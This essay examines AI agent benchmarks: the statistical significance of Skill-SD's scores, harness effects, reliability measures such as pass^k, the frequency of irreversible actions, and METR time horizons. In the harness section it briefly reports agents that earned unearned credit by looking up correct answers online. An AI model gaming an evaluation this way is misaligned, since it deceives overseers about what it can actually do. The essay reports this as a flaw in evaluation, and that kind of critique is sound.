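Small test sets also limit what anyone can conclude from the scores Skill-SD reports. Wang and colleagues write in that paper that AppWorld and Sokoban together "give a more complete picture of agent capabilities". To conclude from two scores that an agent is generally capable, a reader has to assume that the scores aren't luck, that they reflect the model and not the software around it, that the agent could repeat them, and that the tests resemble the work people want done.

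### How much of the lead could be luck

Skill-SD solved 37 of 57 AppWorld tasks, and standard reinforcement learning (GRPO) solved 29. On Sokoban, Skill-SD solved 40 of 64 levels and GRPO solved 33. Both methods would have scored a little differently on different tasks, so some gap would probably appear even if they were equally good.

To see how large a gap luck can produce, suppose both methods have the same true success rate p on AppWorld. The best estimate of p pools their results: (37 + 29)/114 = 0.579. The standard error of the gap, roughly its typical size when only luck is at work, is

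SE = √(p(1 − p) × (1/57 + 1/57)) ≈ 0.092

The actual gap is 0.140, or about 1.5 standard errors (z = 0.140/0.092). Luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. On Sokoban, the gap is 0.109 and the standard error is 0.088, so z is 1.25 and the probability is about 21%. Researchers usually want a probability below 5%, which requires a z of at least 1.96.

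A standard way to combine two independent results is to add the z values and divide by √2:

z = (1.52 + 1.25)/√2 ≈ 1.96

That is right at the usual threshold. The pair therefore gives better evidence than AppWorld alone, but mainly because it contains twice as many tasks. The combined result suggests only that Skill-SD is better on at least one of the benchmarks. The argument for pairing them depends on an improvement on both, and either gap could still be luck. If the true gap on AppWorld is 14 points, this kind of test would need about 190 tasks to detect it four times out of five. The improvement over the untrained model is much less likely to be luck, since that model solved only 5 AppWorld tasks and 8 Sokoban levels.

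The calculation ignores the fact that both methods attempted the same tasks. A paired test uses this fact by counting only the tasks on which the methods disagree. If Skill-SD alone solved b tasks and GRPO alone solved c, then

z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

The difference b − c has to be 8, but the published scores don't determine b and c themselves:

| Solved only by Skill-SD | Solved only by GRPO | z |
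|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 12 | 4 | 2.0 |
| 18 | 10 | 1.5 |
| 28 | 20 | 1.2 |

The third row is roughly what to expect if success on a task with one method is independent of success with the other. In practice, the same tasks are probably easy with both methods, which would make the evidence stronger than the unpaired test suggests. A list of the tasks each model solved would show whether this is true.

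Neither test accounts for random variation in training. Two runs of the same method produce different models, and the main results in Skill-SD give one score per method, without error bars. Suppose scores vary between training runs with a standard deviation of 4 points. If each method is trained once, the gap between two methods then has a standard deviation of 4√2, or about 5.7 points, from training alone. Including the 9.2 points from the choice of tasks brings the standard error to √(9.2² + 5.7²), or about 10.8 points, and lowers z on AppWorld from 1.5 to 1.3. Adding test tasks would not reduce the 5.7 points, but training each method five times and averaging the scores would reduce them to about 2.5.

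Even after training ends, a model gets different scores when it repeats a test. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) found that scores vary by 2.2–6.0% between single runs, and they warn that reported improvements of 2–3% are often no larger than this noise. Skill-SD's leads are well above that range, but its test sets are small.

### What an average hides

Wang and colleagues also average the two accuracies, which gives 63.7% for Skill-SD and 51.2% for GRPO. Among the weaker methods, the averages are misleading. Self-distillation without rewards averages 22.4%, with nearly equal scores on the two tests. The version in which an updated teacher makes the attempts averages 26.5%, with 42.1% on AppWorld and 10.9% on Sokoban. The two averages are close, but the updated-teacher version solves almost twice as many app tasks as self-distillation without rewards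 and about half as many puzzles.

The average may not describe any single agent, either. Skill-SD shows separate training curves for AppWorld and Sokoban, so Wang and colleagues seem to have trained one copy of the model for each. If so, the two scores show that the training method works in both environments, but not that one agent can do both tasks. The copy trained on AppWorld might do badly on Sokoban. When Liu, Guan and colleagues trained a model on one environment at a time, its scores on the others mostly fell.

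How to combine two scores depends on what the agent is for. An agent that scores 80% on apps and 40% on puzzles has the same 60% average as one that scores 40% on apps and 80% on puzzles. In an office where nine jobs in ten resemble the app tasks and the rest resemble the puzzles, the first agent would succeed 76% of the time and the second 44%. If every job instead had an app part and a planning part, and the agent had to get both right, each agent would succeed 32% of the time, assuming the two parts are independent. An agent that scored 60% on both would succeed 36% of the time.

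Current models show such profiles. Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniaBench*, tested 22 models on 644 tasks from consumer apps, business and office work. Two of the models had almost the same overall score:

| Kind of task | Tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation with a simulated user | 354 | 55.4% | 54.8% |
| Single request that needs a chain of tool calls | 200 | 59.0% | 69.0% |
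| Scheduling, allocation and optimisation | 60 | 65.0% | 26.7% |
| Procedures with branches and loops | 30 | 50.0% | 60.0% |
| All tasks | 644 | 57.1% | 56.8% |

The overall gap of 0.3 points is too small to interpret, since repeated runs of two other models varied with standard deviations of 1.07 and 2.68 points. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 39 of the scheduling and optimisation tasks and GLM-5.2 solved 16, a difference that is very unlikely to be luck. These tasks are the benchmark's closest test of planning ahead. The two models are nearly equal on the conversational tasks, where feedback matters most, which is good evidence for reporting the two kinds of task separately. Planning may not explain the whole gap on the scheduling and optimisation tasks, though, because they also offer about 8 tools on average, compared with 65 in the conversations.

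The overall score doesn't show the gap because only 9% of the tasks are of this kind. If all four kinds counted equally, GPT-5.6 Sol would lead 57.3% to 52.6%.

### The software around the model

Every agent score also depends on the harness. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks, with more than one harness for some benchmarks. On Online Mind2Web, a set of website tasks, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness, while OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct. Testing with only one of these harnesses would have favoured one company's models.

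Harnesses written for a particular benchmark usually beat a general one. They had higher accuracy in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. Skill-SD's prompts also contain advice specific to each test. An agent with general competence should need less test-specific help, so a stricter evaluation would use the same model and the same general prompt on both tests.

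More reasoning doesn't reliably help. Kapoor and colleagues compared lower and higher reasoning settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. They say in the abstract that higher reasoning reduced accuracy in most runs, but the 21 include ties, so the results show only that extra reasoning often didn't improve it. For the Claude models, the higher setting allowed just 4,096 tokens of reasoning. The models they tested are also old now, and newer ones did benefit from extra reasoning in Rodionov's experiments with ARC-AGI-3.

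Kapoor and colleagues then used a language model to search the logs of three benchmarks for problems that scores don't reveal. In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent had run into an obstacle such as a crashed browser or a missing file. In eight cases, agents got credit they hadn't earned by finding the correct answers online. In a fourth benchmark, τ-bench, the worked examples in one official harness included real test tasks. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and discarded the results. A score can therefore be too low or too high for reasons unrelated to the agent's ability, and nobody can tell which without reading the logs.

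### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

An agent that solves half of all tasks might solve the same half every time, or it might have an even chance on each task. A single attempt per task can't distinguish these agents, but users would quickly notice the difference.

Two measures separate them. If an agent solves a task with probability p, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

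pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and its chance of succeeding every time is

pass^k = p^k

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers average both over all tasks. τ-bench introduced pass^k in 2024 because a customer-service agent has to treat every customer correctly. With eight attempts per task, an agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest scores 50% on both measures. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on any attempt scores 99.6% on pass@8 and 0.4% on pass^8.

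Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* applies these measures to 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking. Each of 12 models attempted every task 20 times. These are the results for three of them:

| Model | Average success | Solved at least once in 20 attempts | Solved in all 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 91.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.9% | 70.0% | 13.8% |
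| Kimi K2.6 | 37.7% | 84.2% | 3.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.6 look the same on average, but Opus solved 70 tasks every time, while Kimi did so on only 16. Kimi solved more tasks at least once. It failed every attempt on 80 tasks, compared with 152 for Opus.

An agent that solves a task 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of solving it 20 times in a row. GPT-5.4 did this on 25.2% of tasks, much better than its average alone would predict. If it had a 65.4% chance on every task, it would have solved almost none of them 20 times in a row, so it must be very reliable on some tasks and poor on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports a similar mixture for GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 always solved about a third of them, never solved another third, and sometimes solved the rest.

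An agent can be consistent without being accurate, because failing the same tasks every time also counts as consistency. *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a page of Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard, lists one agent with 80.8% accuracy and another with 32.1%, and gives both a consistency score of 0.76.

Which measure matters depends on whether mistakes can be undone. Microsoft restores the original records before every attempt, so 19 failures do no damage as long as one attempt succeeds. Similarly, a programmer who can test an agent's code and discard bad versions can rely mostly on pass@k. For an agent that sends payments, pass^k matters because a wrong payment can't be discarded in the same way. Skill-SD reports accuracy from one attempt per task, so its 64.9% on AppWorld could come from an agent that solves the same tasks every time or from one whose results vary between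 attempts.

### How often real agents do something irreversible

If irreversible actions are rare in practice, an evaluation should perhaps give AppWorld more weight than Sokoban. The largest study of how often they occur comes from Anthropic, which sells agents. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API. Claude judged only 0.8% of them irreversible, and the typical example was an email to a customer.

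This supports giving feedback more weight. When an agent can undo 99% of what it does, it could repair most of its mistakes, so its skill at noticing and fixing them will often decide whether it finishes the job. Microsoft's analysis of failures also supports this. On average across models, 77.5% of failed runs failed mainly because of a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup from which the agent never recovered. Only 12.1% failed mainly because the agent successfully changed the wrong thing, as when Maya's agent paid the wrong Sam.

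But irreversible actions can do much of the harm even when they are rare. For every irreversible call in Anthropic's sample there were 124 others. If agents make errors at the same rate in both groups, the total harm is equal when the average irreversible error does 124 times as much harm as the average reversible one. A mistake in a draft might take a minute to fix, so an irreversible error would only have to do as much harm as about two hours of lost work. Sending a confidential file to the wrong customer could easily do more.

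Benchmark scores usually don't reflect how an agent fails. Kapoor and colleagues note that tests of web agents give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details. They also found agents booking flights with the wrong card.

A small share of calls can also affect a much larger share of tasks. If the 0.8% of calls that are irreversible were spread at random, a task with 50 calls would contain at least one about a third of the time (1 − 0.992^50). They probably cluster in certain kinds of work, which would lower that share, but Anthropic couldn't check because its researchers could only examine individual API calls, not whole episodes. Sampling by call also gives more weight to long jobs with many file edits. Almost half of the calls came from software engineering, where agents can usually restore an earlier version.

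The 0.8% depends heavily on Claude's judgement. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.8% of reversible calls as irreversible, these errors alone would produce the whole figure. If it instead missed half of the irreversible calls, the true share would be 1.6%. Anthropic checked the labels against internal data where it could, but its researchers couldn't read the sampled calls because of privacy rules. A label may also be wrong because reversibility depends on things outside the call, such as whether the user has a backup.

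The study covers one provider's customers in late 2025 and early 2026, and it can't separate real work from tests. It describes what people currently let agents do, and about 80% of the calls came from agents with some safeguard, such as limited permissions or human approval. Companies may keep agents away from irreversible actions because they don't yet trust the agents. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21.5% of tools were irreversible, which suggests that agents have access to many more such actions than they use, although the registry counts tools and not calls.

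It makes sense to use task frequency and the severity of failures for different purposes. Frequency can guide how many tasks of each kind go into a test of everyday usefulness. But when deciding what an agent may do without approval, evaluators need a separate score for irreversible tasks, however rare, because a good average could hide serious failures.

### Work that neither test covers

In AppWorld and Sokoban, as Skill-SD uses them, the agent gets its instructions at the start and works alone, with no user to answer questions. In ThinkingBox, a customer asks for a quiet room but gives the booking reference only if the agent asks for it. The agent also has to tell the customer that the hotel can't guarantee the request. An agent could be excellent at app calls and puzzles and still be bad at handling this kind of conversation.

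The two scores also don't measure long-term memory, because every episode starts afresh, whereas people get better at a job by remembering how the last project went. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's task-length measure, reports that the maintainers of METR's own software fixed several problems in it 5 to 18 times faster than outside programmers did. AI agents performed about as well as METR would expect from the outsiders' times. The comparison covered only a few problems and used models from 2024, but it suggests that familiarity with a project is a large part of competence at real work.

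AppWorld and Sokoban also have answers that a program can check, unlike much professional work, and an agent's success on checkable tasks may not carry over to that work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the longer and more open-ended tasks that METR added to its evaluations in November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models continued to improve quickly but were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

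### Tests with more parts

A benchmark can cover more abilities by including more tasks and labeling the abilities each one requires. *OmniaBench* uses ten labels, including planning, tool use, information gathering, keeping track of the environment and working with users. A model's score for an ability is its average over all tasks with that label.

Ten labels give a more detailed picture than two benchmarks, but they aren't ten separate measurements, because a task can have several labels. If an agent fails a task labelled both "planning" and "tool use" because it formatted one call badly, both scores fall. Researchers would need the kind of factor analysis described earlier to find out how many abilities the labels measure.

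Labels for the causes of failure raise a similar problem. *OmniaBench* attributes 36.7% of Claude Opus 4.7's errors to poor planning, another 31.0% mainly to giving up early or not reflecting enough, and a much smaller share to mistakes in the tool calls themselves. Microsoft's results seem to show the opposite, with 77.5% of failures attributed to tool use. But the two studies used different categories, as well as different tasks and models. If an agent stops looking after a lookup returns nothing, Microsoft would count its failure to recover under tool use, while *OmniaBench* might count it as giving up early. Researchers can't use either figure to determine whether agents need better planning or better use of feedback until they apply the same categories to the same logs.

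METR's measure takes a different approach and places tasks on a single scale: the time they take a skilled person. For each model, METR fits a curve that is equivalent to

P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the human time for the task, β sets how steeply success declines, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. With h = 2 hours and β = 1, the model would solve 80% of half-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks. The horizon says how difficult a task the model can do, not how long it can run.

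Human time makes very different tasks comparable and leaves room for progress, but the estimates are rough. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) estimates Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. METR (2026) then enlarged the collection from 170 to 228 tasks, which narrowed the interval. But only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only 5 of those. By May 2026, METR was warning that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable.

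The same proportional increase in human completion time can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks with a more flexible curve. Among tasks that take humans about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

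METR's horizon is also based mostly on tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR applied the same method to computer tasks that require looking at a screen, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter. A single horizon can therefore be as misleading about general competence as an average of AppWorld and Sokoban scores.

METR rated its longer tasks on 16 factors that make real work "messier" than a benchmark, including whether the agent could make a mistake that it couldn't undo. Models did worse on messier tasks, though their scores improved at a similar rate on messy and clean ones. But METR added this factor into one total along with others, such as limited resources and real-time coordination, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of irreversible mistakes. Very few of the tasks punished a single mistake, partly because such tasks make it more expensive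 to measure how long humans take. A model could therefore reach a long time horizon without showing that it can avoid a first move that makes the task impossible, which a small Sokoban level can test in a few steps.
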